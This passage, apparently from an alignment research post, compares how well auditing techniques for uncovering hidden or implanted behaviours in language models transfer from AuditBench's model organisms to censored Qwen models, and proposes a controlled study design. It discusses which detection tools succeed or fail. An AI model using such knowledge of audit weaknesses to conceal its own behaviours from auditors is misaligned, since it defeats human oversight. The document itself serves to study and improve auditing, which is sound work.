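Results on AuditBench have a correlation of 0.1 with results on either Qwen model. These five approaches rank in the same order on both Qwen models, and across all nine techniques that Casademunt and colleagues compared, results on the two models have a correlation of 0.7. The results therefore carried over fairly well from one censored model to the other, but hardly at all from AuditBench's model organisms to the censored models.

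This comparison is too crude to settle the question. On Qwen3 32B, text completion beat steering by only 0.2 percentage points, and swapping the two would change the correlation with AuditBench from 0.1 to −0.3. The scoring also differed. On AuditBench an agent had to work out an unknown behaviour, while on Qwen3 a judge with the answers counted the facts in each reply. Good evidence often did not help AuditBench's agent, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring rather than the models.

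A proper test would keep everything the same except the origin of the behaviour. AuditBench's smaller models could allow this. Sheshadri and colleagues built them from Qwen3 14B, which belongs to the same family as the censored models. If Qwen3 14B censors the same subjects, one agent with one set of tools could look for implanted behaviours in the AuditBench versions and for censorship in the original. Looking for both in one model would be less safe, because further training can weaken censorship. Researchers would need to give the agent the same budget and prior information in both tasks, and avoid tuning the tools on either set of models.

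They would also need to know how stable each ranking is across different sets of models. Suppose the rankings from two separate sets of model organisms correlate at 0.6, and those from two sets of deployed models correlate at 0.7. Even if the tools' true merits were the same on both kinds of model, the expected correlation between the kinds would be only about √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.65. A result of 0.5 would then be quite encouraging, because the right comparison is 0.65 rather than 1.

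Comparing rankings can also miss a complete failure. The three white-box tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave no help with natural behaviours, but if they had ranked in the same order as on model organisms, the correlation would still have been 1. A study of transfer should therefore also report how much better each tool does than ordinary chat on each kind of model.
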